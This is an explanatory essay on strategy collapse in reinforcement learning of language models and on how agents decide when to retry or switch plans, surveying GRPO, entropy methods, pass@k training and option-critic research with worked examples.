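The six-legged robot needed 40 million simulated tests to fill its archive. A large language model gets a broad repertoire without such a search, because it learns from text in which people solve similar problems in different ways. It may find the area of a triangle with coordinates on one attempt and with trigonometry on the next. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make its answers more reliable. This training can concentrate the model's probability on one way of solving a problem, which researchers call strategy collapse.

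### Reinforcing the better answers

The rewards usually come from a program that checks the result, for example by comparing a maths answer with the known one or running tests on code. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The language model is the policy, and each action is a token, which is a word or part of a word.

A widely used algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the program gives each answer a reward r. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage:

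Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

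GRPO also limits each update by clipping. Once a token in a good answer has become 20% more likely than it was when the model wrote the answer, raising its probability further no longer improves the objective. A similar limit applies to tokens in bad answers.

The reward depends only on the result, so correct solutions by algebra and by geometry both earn 1. If algebra works slightly more often, it gets slightly more reinforcement, and the next group of answers will contain more algebra.

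### How a small advantage takes over

Suppose, in a simple model, that strategy A succeeds 80% of the time and strategy B 70%, and that the language model starts by using each half the time. Each training step multiplies a strategy's weight by exp(η × success rate), where η is the learning rate. The logarithm of the ratio of A's weight to B's then grows by 0.1η per step, so the share of attempts that use B falls toward zero.

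| η × number of steps | Share of answers using A | Success rate | Success rate if A stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75.0% | 35.0% |
| 10 | 73% | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| 20 | 88% | 78.8% | 8.3% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 79.9% | 0.5% |

Training raises the success rate by almost five points, which is the largest gain possible. Late in training, between the third row and the fourth, success in unchanged conditions rises by only 1.1 points, while B becomes about eighteen times rarer.

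B is also slow to return, because the model learns only from answers it writes. In the last row, a group of 16 answers has about a 10% chance of including any that use B. If A stopped working, most groups would contain only failures, and the model would learn nothing from them under GRPO.

### Defining a strategy by its response to training

In a real network, strategies share the same weights, so reinforcing one can change another. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, use this fact to define what a strategy is. Let Uᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of answer i, which is the direction in which changing the network's weights makes that answer more likely fastest. Reinforcing answer j then changes the log-probability of answer i by about:

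η Aⱼ Kᵢⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ = Uᵢ · Uⱼ

Reinforcing one answer also reinforces another if their K is positive, and suppresses it if their K is negative. Two answers belong to the same strategy if their K is positive and they respond in nearly the same way to updates on all the other answers under study. They must also have the same close neighbours, which ensures that strategies don't overlap.

Huang and colleagues checked whether this definition, which doesn't refer to algebra or geometry, matches what a reader would call a method. They had another language model sort correct answers to maths problems by method. Pairs of answers that used the same method had much stronger positive coupling than pairs that used different methods, whose coupling was weak or negative. Reinforcing algebraic answers can therefore make geometric ones less likely, even when every geometric answer is correct.

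### The concentration theorem

Huang and colleagues derive an equation for ν, the share of a model's answers to a question that use a given strategy:

Δν = η ν f + noise

Here f is the strategy's fitness, which measures how much updates on all the training questions favour it. A strategy that is correct for one question can still become less common because it is rarely useful for the others. The change is also proportional to ν, so a strategy that is already common gains more from the same fitness.

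Their theorem states that, after a short initial period, one strategy will hold at least 1 − ζ of the probability for a question, and will keep it until about step 1/η. This happens with probability at least 1 − δ, where ζ and δ can be small but must be larger than η. The theorem covers GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO. It requires many training and test questions from the same source, a test accuracy that stays strictly between 0 and 100%, and these relations between the learning rate, the clipping limit c and the answer length L:

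η ≪ c < 1 ≪ L ≪ 1/η ≪ L³

A learning rate of one millionth and answers of 1,000 tokens would fit, since 1,000 is much less than a million, which is much less than a billion.

The proof assumes that the couplings, the advantages and the mix of answers within each strategy stay fixed while the strategies' shares change, and that certain exact cancellations between gradients don't occur. At a crucial point, it shows that the drift towards concentration is positive, then subtracts error terms and assumes the result is still positive. That is plausible when the errors are small, but the proof doesn't establish that they are small enough in any particular training run.

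### Does accuracy need several strategies?

Concentration on one strategy doesn't by itself explain why training sometimes fails badly, because accuracy in the two-strategy model rises as B disappears. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, several standard methods improved for a while and then abruptly lost much of their accuracy. On AIME 2026, a set of hard competition mathematics problems, every standard method eventually collapsed.

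To explain this, they offer a second theorem. Across N test questions, the number of usable strategies must be at least of the order of:

m × N^(P − γ)

Here m is the smallest number of strategies that any question had at the start, P is the model's accuracy, and γ limits how often a strategy for one question produces the correct answer to another. They argue that training reduces the number of strategies until the model can no longer meet this bound, and accuracy then has to fall.

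The bound is too weak to support that conclusion. It counts strategies for different questions separately, so a model with one strategy for each of 500 questions has 500 strategies. With an accuracy of 80%, four equally likely strategies per question at the start, a γ close to zero, and the constant from the proof, the bound is about 185. A model that had collapsed to one strategy on every question would still easily meet it.

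The two theorems also disagree about how fast the policy changes. In the first, one strategy takes over in far fewer steps than an answer has tokens. In the second, the factor m comes from an estimate that the policy barely changes over the same period. With answers of 1,000 tokens and a learning rate of one in a million, that estimate allows probabilities to change by about a tenth of a percent in 1,000 steps. The two estimates can't both describe the same training run. The drops in accuracy are real, but the proofs do not show that losing alternative strategies caused them.

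### A warning before the drop

Tracking every strategy's share during training would be impractical, so Huang and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI). For each answer in a group, they compute vᵢ, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the raw scores that the network gives to possible next tokens. Then:

MEI = ‖Σ vᵢ‖² / Σ ‖vᵢ‖²

MEI is about 1 when the gradients from a group's 16 answers point in unrelated directions, and 16 when they all point in exactly the same direction. The alarm threshold is 1.013, three standard deviations above the normal level for two models before reinforcement learning. For gradients of equal length, this is an average cosine similarity of less than 0.001, where 1 means identical directions, so even very slight alignment triggers the alarm.

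During GRPO training, MEI crossed the threshold early, well before its final surge and the drop in accuracy. That gives developers time to act but doesn't tell them when the drop will come. A low MEI doesn't prove safety, because the supporting proof shows that similar values of v imply similar updates to the network's weights but doesn't establish the reverse.

GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, was an exception to the pattern of collapse. Huang and colleagues note that with only four choices, many questions share the same answer, which violates a condition of their second theorem. Under their theory, then, concentrating on one strategy need not reduce accuracy on this benchmark.

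### Why a fixed penalty can fail

A common remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from its original policy. The usual measure of this movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With a penalty of weight β, the best share for each strategy is proportional to:

(original share) × exp(R/β)

R is the strategy's average reward. When A succeeds 80% of the time and B 70%, a β of 0.1 leaves A with 73% of the answers, however long training lasts, while a β of 0.02 leaves it with 99.3%. The penalty can therefore keep the model using B, but only if the designer makes it strong enough relative to the difference in reward.

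Huang and colleagues prove that no fixed β is strong enough for every reward gap. They extend the result to forward KL divergence, which penalises the model heavily for dropping anything it used to do, and to Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares both policies with their average. Their formulas imply that, starting from an even split, A reaches 99% when the reward gap is about 1.8β with the JS penalty, 4.6β with the ordinary KL penalty and 50β with forward KL.

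This result does not show that penalties fail in general, since a designer could raise the penalty's weight, β, or change it during training. But a strong penalty resists any departure from the original model, so it also holds back improvements that have nothing to do with diversity.

### Mesh Learning

Huang and colleagues' own remedy, Mesh Learning, balances the strategies and lets them improve together. Before training, another language model suggests four methods for each question, without calculations or answers. For each suggestion, the model being trained considers whether the method suits the question, then writes a separate group of answers. At test time, it has to propose a method itself.

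The second component compares how much each strategy has grown. For strategy i, let zᵢ be the average log-probability of its correct answers now, and zᵢ⁰ the same average under the original model. The method turns the differences into shares that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ − zᵢ⁰) / Σ exp(zⱼ − zⱼ⁰)

It then penalises the distance between these shares and an even split. Suppose the correct answers for one of four strategies have gained 2 units of log-probability and the others have gained none. The first strategy's share is 71% and each of the others has 10%, so the penalty pushes the first down and the others up. If all four gain 2 units, each has a 25% share and there is no penalty. Measuring growth from the original model also avoids a bias against strategies that need longer answers.

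The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over four attempts per question. Each cell gives the best standard method's score first and Mesh Learning's second. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. For Phi-4-mini and for LiveCodeBench, the only standard methods were GRPO and DAPO.

| Model | AIME 2026 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.0 → 13.3 | 13.3 → 16.7 | 71.8 → 73.4 | 34.3 → 36.7 | – |
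| Qwen3-4B | 43.3 → 56.7 | 43.3 → 48.3 | 84.3 → 86.8 | 45.8 → 47.9 | 52.2 → 56.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 25.0 → 33.3 | 24.1 → 30.8 | 79.9 → 83.2 | 23.0 → 34.5 | 32.7 → 36.3 |

Mesh Learning came first in every comparison. Most gains were modest, and the largest was equivalent to solving about four more problems on AIME, which has only 30 a year. The coach's suggestions alone don't explain the gains, because when Huang and colleagues added them to the standard methods without the balancing term, accuracy usually changed little and sometimes fell.

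In theory, training with the balancing term moves towards a stable state in which every strategy keeps some probability, if such a state exists and at least while the network's gradients stay roughly fixed. Huang and colleagues do not claim that such a state always exists. The term also protects only strategies that produce correct answers in training. Like SMERL with a strict limit on lost return, it gives the model no reason to keep a method that fails now but would work after the environment changes.

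The tests used questions in mathematics, science and programming that didn't change while the model worked on them, and nothing made a previously good method fail. The results show that preserving several methods can improve ordinary accuracy, but the tests didn't measure whether a model can switch between them when conditions change.

### Entropy can stay high while accuracy rises

Other researchers try to prevent narrowing by controlling entropy, usually averaged over tokens. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports Cui and colleagues' (2025) explanation that entropy falls mainly when the tokens with high advantages are already likely, because reinforcing a likely token makes the distribution more peaked. Cui and colleagues therefore limit the updates on those tokens.

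Jin and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics could improve without a lasting loss of entropy. They tuned an entropy bonus automatically, much as soft actor-critic does, with the model's entropy before training as the target. Entropy dipped at first, then returned to near its starting level and stayed there. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of a model trained with ordinary GRPO, which improved quickly, lost most of its entropy and levelled off.

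Nevertheless, entropy did not reliably predict performance. Its correlation with average accuracy during training ranged from −0.89 on programming problems to 0.63 on following instructions. On three of the five mathematics benchmarks, entropy was almost uncorrelated with average accuracy, but its correlation with solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts was between 0.46 and 0.59. One would expect this if entropy helps preserve alternative solutions that contribute little to average accuracy.

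With a clipping limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the objective stops rewarding the increase, while a token at 80% can rise to 96%. Raising the upper limit to 28% lets rare tokens in good answers rise further, and in these experiments it was enough to stop entropy from collapsing. Entropy also tended to be lower with smaller and less varied training sets, even though a model trained on about 600 problems was roughly as accurate as one trained on 17,000.

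Narrowing may also make it harder for a model to detect its own mistakes. After GRPO training, the model gave higher probabilities to both its correct and its incorrect answers, and the gap between them shrank. The effect was worse when Jin and colleagues deliberately lowered entropy. A smaller gap makes the model's probabilities less useful for detecting a failing approach, even if the model still has another available.

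### What happens when the model acts

A mathematics model writes its answer in one go, whereas an agent acts, reads the result and acts again. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train research agents that can use tools up to 75 times per task. They argue that losing a little randomness early in the task can remove whole branches of the search, because the first choices determine which person or source the agent investigates.

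In some of Tai and colleagues' runs, entropy fell sharply while there was still room for improvement, and the agents increasingly repeated a narrow set of searches. Because an agent should become more certain as it learns, they intervene only when a sustained fall in entropy coincides with a plateau in reward. They then return to a saved copy of the model from before the fall and resume training with a lower learning rate and a stronger entropy bonus, which they use as a response to collapse rather than a permanent part of the objective.

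Entropy doesn't always stay low in agents, however. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained agents to do household tasks in a text-based world and to shop on a simulated website. Entropy first fell as the agents learned the correct format for their actions. It then rose sharply, fell again, and repeated the cycle.

Li and colleagues attribute the rise to interference between answers. Successful and failed attempts at these tasks have very similar internal representations in the network, so an update that suppresses a failure also suppresses successes. Probability shifts from valid behaviour and spreads over everything else, making the attempts more varied. The interference then weakens, and training can reinforce the successful ones again, which makes the attempts similar once more.

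The extra entropy during these eruptions was mostly useless, with agents repeating sentences and selecting product features that did not appear on the page. Li and colleagues added a training term that separates the representations of successful and failed attempts. It raised one agent's success rate on the shopping task by about 3 percentage points. In another training run, where ordinary GRPO had ended with no successes, it brought the success rate to 80%. Reducing harmful randomness can therefore improve an agent, as can preserving useful variety.

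Varied environments might give an agent a better reason to stay flexible. In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 1,978 environments with databases and working tools, and found that entropy grew fairly steadily as agents trained across them. They suggest that unfamiliar tools kept the agents exploring. But they also used the 28% clipping limit, which alone raised entropy in Jin and colleagues' experiments, and they did not report how entropy changed with fewer environments.

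The evidence is clearer that training on many environments makes agents more capable in new ones. As the number of training environments rose from zero to 1,978, the average score on four groups of test tasks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with most of the gain coming from the first 500 environments. But agents may still learn only one good approach for each kind of environment, with no alternative for when it fails.

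### Rewarding at least one success

Another approach is to change what counts as success. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

To estimate it from n attempts with c successes, one computes the chance that a random selection of k attempts contains at least one success:

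1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 4 successes in 16 attempts, the estimate for pass@4 is 73%.

A model can be trained to maximize pass@k instead of the accuracy of single answers. In the simplest version, it writes k answers, and each receives a reward of 1 if any of them is correct. This puts more weight on hard problems, because the slope of pass@k with respect to p, the chance that a single answer is correct, is k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k at 4, a small improvement in p counts for about 2.9 times as much as in ordinary training when p is 10%, but only 0.03 times as much when p is 80%.

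Training for pass@k doesn't automatically preserve a second strategy. Suppose strategy A succeeds on 80% of attempts and strategy B on 70%, with failures occurring at random. Four attempts with A produce at least one success 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% for an even mix of A and B, so using A alone is still better. Mixing strategies improves pass@k only when they fail on different problems.

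Suppose instead that each strategy always works on some problems and never on others, and that the model can't tell in advance which strategy will work on a given problem. Both work on 60% of problems, only A on 20%, only B on 10%, and neither on the remaining 10%. A still solves 80% and B 70%, but the best mixture now depends on k.

| Attempts that count (k) | Best share for A | Success on one attempt | Success on at least one of k |
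|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 67% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 56% | 75.6% | 88.3% |
| 8 | 52% | 75.2% | 89.9% |

With k at 4, the model loses about four points on a single attempt but gains eight over four attempts. If A then stopped working altogether, the model would still solve 63% of problems in four attempts, whereas a model trained for single attempts would solve none. The second strategy survives because it is useful during training, unlike the spare route across the river. This helps only when the model can try again and something can check the result. Maths problems usually meet both conditions, but an agent can't take back an email it sent by mistake.

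Pass@k is also useful for testing models trained in other ways. Huang and colleagues cite Liang and colleagues (2026), who found that pass@1 can improve while pass@k for large k gets worse. When Jin and colleagues made more updates from each batch of answers, training rewards rose and average accuracy on the mathematics tests barely changed, but average pass@64 fell. Mesh Learning raised pass@k without training on it. With 128 attempts per problem, it beat the standard methods by 33 and 29 percentage points on the two AIME sets with Qwen3-4B, and by about 7 points on each with Qwen2.5-7B.

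### Useful sharpening or lost ability?

Developers want some narrowing. A model that uses five methods for a problem, three of them unreliable, should learn to prefer the other two. Users often see only one answer, so a model that is right 80% of the time is better for them than a more varied one that is right 75% of the time. Little is lost if the neglected methods remain in the network and a suitable prompt can bring them back.

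The main dispute is whether the other strategies remain in the model at all. Huang and colleagues probed their models with prompts and found that distinct strategies became increasingly inaccessible, which they regard as harmful contraction rather than harmless pruning. The falls in pass@k for large k also suggest that strategies are lost, since a method that had only become less common should still appear in enough attempts. But the number of attempts needed can be very large. In the two-strategy model, B appears about once in 150 answers when η times the number of steps is 50, and about once in 22,000 when it is 100. At the second rate, 128 attempts would usually miss B, so we can't tell from a low pass@128 whether an ability has vanished or is just very rare.

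For a model that answers fixed questions, the evidence supports moderate sharpening, with some protection against the late drops in accuracy. Sharpening poses a greater risk to an agent in a changing world, but the share of first attempts that use B is the wrong measure of that risk. An agent could start with A 99.3% of the time and still switch to B whenever A produced an error, if its training had included such errors. If A never stops working in training, the agent gets no practice at switching.

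## How does an agent know when to switch, and to what?

When a plan fails, an agent often can't tell whether the obstacle is temporary or permanent, so it has to guess whether to wait or switch. A traveller who finds a bridge shut can take the ferry, but waiting is quicker if the bridge has only lifted to let a boat through. An agent that switches too early abandons plans that would have worked and keeps spending effort on changing plans, while one that persists too long wastes time on a plan that can't succeed.

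### Commitment in a changing world

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compared "bold" agents, which rarely reconsider their plans, with "cautious" agents, which often do, in simulated worlds that changed at different speeds. The worlds were simplified versions of Tileworld, a grid on which holes appear and disappear, and the agent scored by moving to the holes. Reconsidering takes time, and the world may change again while the agent is thinking. The experiments showed that committing to a plan can be worthwhile even though the agent sometimes misses a better option.

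In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the test in a richer Tileworld, where the agent has to carry tiles to the holes. She ran 51 trials for each combination of 14 degrees of commitment and 11 speeds of change. The least committed agent stopped to consider every change it noticed, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before finishing its current plan. The most committed agent scored significantly higher than the least committed one at every speed except the slowest and the fastest.

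The benefit of commitment rose with the speed of change, peaked, and then declined. In a slow world, the agent has few new options and plenty of time to consider them. As the world speeds up, the agent loses more by pausing to consider options. At very high speeds, it completes only a small share of its tasks, so it loses more by passing over a good opportunity, which offsets some of the benefit of the time saved.

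These agents mostly had to decide whether to drop a workable plan for a new opportunity. The strategy also made an exception for options that looked important enough. The results therefore support ignoring minor distractions, but not signs that the current plan has failed.

### Working through a plan library

A simple way to handle failure is to write several plans in advance and try another when one fails. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, describe how belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, a long-established type of agent program, do this. Each plan in the agent's library states which goal it serves and when the agent can use it. Their example is an agent that wants to go home:

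| Plan | When the agent can use it | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Train | A train is due | Walk to the station, check the train, catch it, walk home |
| Bicycle | It isn't raining and the agent has a bicycle | Cycle home |
| Bus | Always | Walk to the stop, check the buses, catch one, walk home |

The agent picks a plan whose condition holds and runs it. If a step fails, the agent checks all the conditions again, rules out the plans it has already tried, and picks from the rest. For example, if it starts raining while the agent waits for a cancelled train, it can no longer cycle instead. When no usable plan remains, the agent reports that it has failed.

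After the train plan fails, the agent is at the station, and its bicycle may still be at the office. If the only condition for cycling is that the agent has a bicycle, that would let it choose a plan it can't carry out from where it is.

Falling back on other plans also makes the agent much harder to test. Suppose all three plans stay usable and any step can fail. Without fallback, there are 12 possible runs, of which three succeed and nine fail. With fallback, there are 165, because the agent can try another plan after a failure at any step. Winikoff and Cranefield found that failure handling enlarged the range of possible behaviour far more than they had expected.

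The library's order of preference can also go out of date. In *Integrating Learning into a BDI Agent for Environments with Changing Dynamics*, Singh, Sardina and colleagues let the agent learn which plan to select. A confidence measure controls how heavily the agent relies on what it has learned, so it can relearn whenever conditions change. The paper demonstrates this on an energy management controller.

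The basic library rule allows each plan only one attempt. This makes sense if a failure means the plan can't work, but it is wasteful if the failure came from a temporary fault.

### Retry or switch?

Suppose an agent depends on a software tool that has a 30% chance of being permanently down. If it isn't down, each call still fails 40% of the time, independently of the others. After *n* failures in a row, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the tool is permanently down:

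P(down | n failures) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4ⁿ)

The top of the fraction is the chance that the tool is down, in which case every call fails. The bottom is that same chance plus the chance that the tool is working but has failed *n* times by bad luck.

Whether to try again also depends on the costs. Let *c* be the cost of a call and *S* the cost of switching to another tool that is certain to work, including any loss from a worse result. Let *p* be the chance that the next call succeeds. Calling once more, and switching if that fails, costs c + (1 − p)S on average, while switching immediately costs S. The agent should therefore call again only if:

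S / c > 1 / p

| Failures in a row | Chance the tool is permanently down | Chance the next call works | Call again only if switching costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 42% | 2.4 calls |
| 1 | 52% | 29% | 3.5 calls |
| 2 | 73% | 16% | 6.1 calls |
| 3 | 87% | 8% | 12.8 calls |
| 4 | 94% | 3% | 29.6 calls |

If switching takes as much work as five calls, the agent should retry once and then switch. If it takes as much as ten, a second retry is worthwhile, even though the tool is by then 73% likely to be down. If it takes only as much as two, the agent should use the other tool from the start. Since *p* falls with every failure, once a retry stops being worthwhile, no later retry will be.

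A failure is stronger evidence of a permanent outage when the tool is normally reliable. If a tool failed only 15% of the time when working, a single failure would raise the probability of a permanent outage from 30% to 74%. A fixed rule such as "retry three times" can't suit both reliable and unreliable tools.

The backup tool may also fail. If the agent can move freely between tools whose faults are unrelated, it should always try the one with the highest chance of success per unit of resources used. Suppose trying the backup uses the resources of two calls to the original and works half the time, which gives it a 25% chance per call's worth of resources. The original's chance is 29% after one failure and 16% after two, so the agent should retry it once and then try the backup. If the backup turns out to be permanently broken, the agent should return to the original, even though the plan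 library's rule would forbid going back.

### When a retry isn't a fresh start

This calculation assumes that a failed call did nothing. But when a call times out, the agent may not know whether the tool carried out the request. If it did, retrying or switching to another payment service could send a payment twice, so the agent should first find out whether the original payment went through.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tests how language models handle this decision. It counts a retry as justified if the agent has proof that the first request never ran, or if it can use an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. Some tests also offered a second, irrelevant key. When this key was described as a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions, compared with 39 of 40 when it was described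 as an "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly every time, so not all recent models are sensitive to the wording.

The calculation also assumes failures are independent. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) argues that they often aren't for language models, because failed attempts stay in the model's context (the text it reads before acting) and influence what it does next. It cites a report of agents that kept calling the same wrong address after an early mistake.

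Suppose a working tool's failure rate rises from 40% to 60% after the first failure because the agent repeats its own error. After two failures, the chance that the tool is down is 64%, compared with 73% if the rate had stayed at 40%, since the agent may have caused the failures. But the next call is also less likely to work (14% instead of 16%), so the agent has less reason to retry in the same way. Clearing the failed attempts from its context may help more than changing tools.

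### Persistence in recent models

Some language models give up on a failing approach much more readily than others. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) studies agents that use a computer's command line when an unfamiliar obstacle blocks a strategy that would normally work. It counts an attempt as a retry if the agent repeats the failed strategy or makes a superficial change that keeps the same mistaken assumption.

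| Model | Runs with at least one retry | Chance that one retry leads straight to another |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.4% | 10% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 18.1% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8% | 40% |
| Grok-4.20 | 40.7% | 45% |

GPT-5.4-mini retried in fewer runs than Kimi-2.6, but after a first retry, it was about eight times as likely to retry again. A single retry may be a reasonable check, so a long series of retries is better evidence that an agent is stuck.

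Models can also give up too soon. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), actions fail at random 15% of the time, so trying again is usually sensible. GPT-OSS 20B never retried immediately after a timeout. GPT-5.4 eventually retried 58.6% of the time, but this fell to 43.6% in a harder version where the tools' functions also changed. *ScrambleToolBench* attributes this to models struggling to tell random faults from real changes. But part of the fall may be justified, because a failure is more likely to be permanent when tools can change. Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a persistent memory in the harder version raised its retry rate from 59.8% to 75.6%.

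Knowing when to leave a goal and choosing a good replacement are separate skills. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) uses a game in which people tend to keep pursuing a goal long after a better one is available. GPT-5 persisted even longer than people, but when it switched, it picked the best alternative as efficiently as they did. Qwen3 32B was about as persistent as people but completed fewer goals, possibly because it chose worse alternatives. Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, switched more often than the task required.

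### How an RL option ends

A reinforcement learning agent can learn a stopping rule instead of calculating one. For an RL option, this rule is a termination function, β(s), which gives the probability of stopping in state *s*. When the RL option stops, a higher-level policy chooses the next one, which may be the same one.

In a method called option-critic, the agent learns β from the task reward. It compares Q(s, ω), the expected return from continuing with RL option ω, with V(s), the expected return from choosing afresh:

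A(s, ω) = Q(s, ω) − V(s)

Training makes stopping less likely when A is positive and more likely when it is negative. But if the higher-level policy always picks the best RL option, V equals the highest Q. A is then zero for the best RL option and negative for all the others, so training never makes the agent more likely to continue, and small errors in the estimates can make it stop. In practice, the agent may learn to stop after almost every step, losing the benefit of multi-step behaviour.

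In *Soft Options Critic*, Lobo and Jordan (2019) gave an agent entropy bonuses for varying both its choice of RL option and its actions within each option. They trained it to find a goal in a grid of four connected rooms and moved the goal after 1,000 episodes. The agent recovered faster than ordinary option-critic, which they attributed to its more varied policies. It was still learning after the move, so it relearned faster but did not necessarily switch to a plan it already had.

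A designer can discourage an agent from switching constantly by penalising it each time it ends an RL option, which is a behaviour with its own stopping rule. This penalty is called a deliberation cost. With a fixed cost η, training makes stopping more likely only when A + η is negative, where A is the estimated advantage of continuing the current option over choosing again. If η is too small, the agent still stops too often, and if it is too large, the agent persists with a behaviour that no longer works.

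*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* instead sets the cost by how much the current RL option is worth compared with its best rival:

C(s, ω) = max(0, Q(s, ω) − highest Q of any other RL option)

Suppose the current RL option is worth 10 and its best rival 9. The penalty for stopping, η, is 1, so the agent tends to continue. If an obstacle then reduces the current option's value to 6, the penalty falls to zero and A becomes 6 − 9 = −3, so the agent tends to stop. With a fixed penalty of 4, A + η would still be 1, so the agent would tend to continue.

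A separate part of the agent learns to predict this penalty. The agent can't learn it just by maximising its return, because the penalty can only lower the return, so the best penalty would always be zero.

The method, OC², was tested in Pinball, where an agent steers a ball around obstacles. After 250 episodes, either the goal moved or the obstacles changed to block the learned path. The table shows success rates over ten training runs. The flexible cost shrinks as an RL option runs longer.

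| Condition | Fixed cost | Flexible cost | OC² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout, 250 episodes | 92.6% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| New goal, first 10 episodes | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| New goal, all 250 episodes | 87.8% | 89.3% | 96.8% |
| New obstacles, first 10 episodes | 87% | 74% | 100% |
| New obstacles, all 250 episodes | 98.8% | 96.1% | 99.9% |

OC² handled the new obstacles without failing in the first ten episodes of any run. After the change, it averaged 198 steps per episode, compared with 374 for the fixed cost and 760 for the flexible cost. However, it was already the best method before the change, so better switching may not explain its whole advantage. The Pinball results measure success and speed, not how often the agent changed RL options when its path was blocked.

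In a test of three methods in the four rooms, the agent reached the goal fastest with the method whose RL options ran for an intermediate time. With the flexible cost, each option ran for 27 steps on average before stopping, and the agent took 69 steps to reach the goal. With OC², each ran for 3 steps, and the agent reached the goal in 19. With ordinary option-critic, each stopped after 1.5 steps, the agent often chose the same one again, and it needed 27 steps to reach the goal.

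OC² depends on value estimates that can be out of date after a change. Suppose the current plan has an estimated value of 10 and the alternative has 5. The current plan then becomes worthless, and each update moves its estimate 1% of the way to zero. The estimate takes 69 updates to fall below 5. The predicted cost of stopping also takes time to adjust, so the agent may keep following the plan even longer. The delay is longest for a plan that used to be much better than its alternatives.

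The agent in the tool example became 87% certain of a permanent breakdown after only three failures because it had allowed for that possibility from the start. A value estimate that simply averages past outcomes doesn't represent that possibility.

### Switching planning styles after a stall

A plan can also stall without producing an error message. *Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that detects such stalls and switches to a different style of planning.

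The plans in its repertoire are prompts for a language model. Each prompt contains the same description of the task and the available actions, plus rules about how to gather information, judge progress, commit to actions and respond to repeated failure. Xu and colleagues search for good prompts with a version of MAP-Elites, using a 10 by 10 grid with two behaviour descriptors:

- Interaction intensity is the share of actions that gather information.
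- Goal-directedness is the share of actions that reach a milestone, out of those that reach one, backtrack or repeat something of little value.

The search creates a new prompt by rewording the rules that distinguish two existing prompts and adding them to a third. It sometimes revises the result using lessons from earlier attempts, strengthening rules associated with progress and weakening or removing those associated with stalls. It then runs the new prompt and scores it for success and efficiency.

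During a task, the agent follows one prompt at a time and saves a checkpoint whenever it reaches a milestone, such as delivering an object. If its recorded progress doesn't change for 10 steps, it does the following:

1. Return the environment, the agent's history and its recorded progress to the last checkpoint.
2. Find the prompts it hasn't tried since that checkpoint.
3. Switch to the one whose descriptors are furthest from those of the current prompt.

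Reaching a new milestone clears the list of tried prompts. If the agent runs out of untried prompts first, it clears the list and starts again.

Xu and colleagues tested this in a simulated house, where the agent had to find food or other objects and carry them to a destination within 2,000 steps. It could carry two objects at a time, or three with a container. The table shows success rates with GPT-4 as the language model and, for comparison, those of a rule-based planner.

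| Agent | Food | Other objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based planner | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Archive, no switching | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Archive, switching with simpler selection | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Archive, switching with full selection | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The archive was of little use without switching. The version that had an archive but followed one prompt throughout scored well below CoELA, an existing GPT-4 agent that averaged 0.39. With both switching and full selection, the new agent beat CoELA and used about 10% fewer tokens. In one example, the agent without switching repeated a long exploration on its second trip and ran out of steps. The agent using the full method collected nearby objects first and had time for another delivery.

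Choosing a prompt in simpler ways, by quality alone or at random, achieved 0.10 of the total gain of 0.16, so most of the benefit came from switching prompts at all. But some of that 0.10 may have come from returning to the checkpoint. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues would need to test an agent that returns to the checkpoint and retries with the same prompt.

Always switching to the prompt furthest from the current one can also lead the agent back to a prompt much like one that has already failed. Suppose the current prompt has descriptors of (0.8, 0.2), and the alternatives are at (0.7, 0.3), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.9). The agent switches to (0.2, 0.9). If that stalls too, it switches to (0.7, 0.3), which is almost the same as the first prompt. Measuring distance from every prompt already tried would avoid this, but a very different prompt still may not suit the problem.

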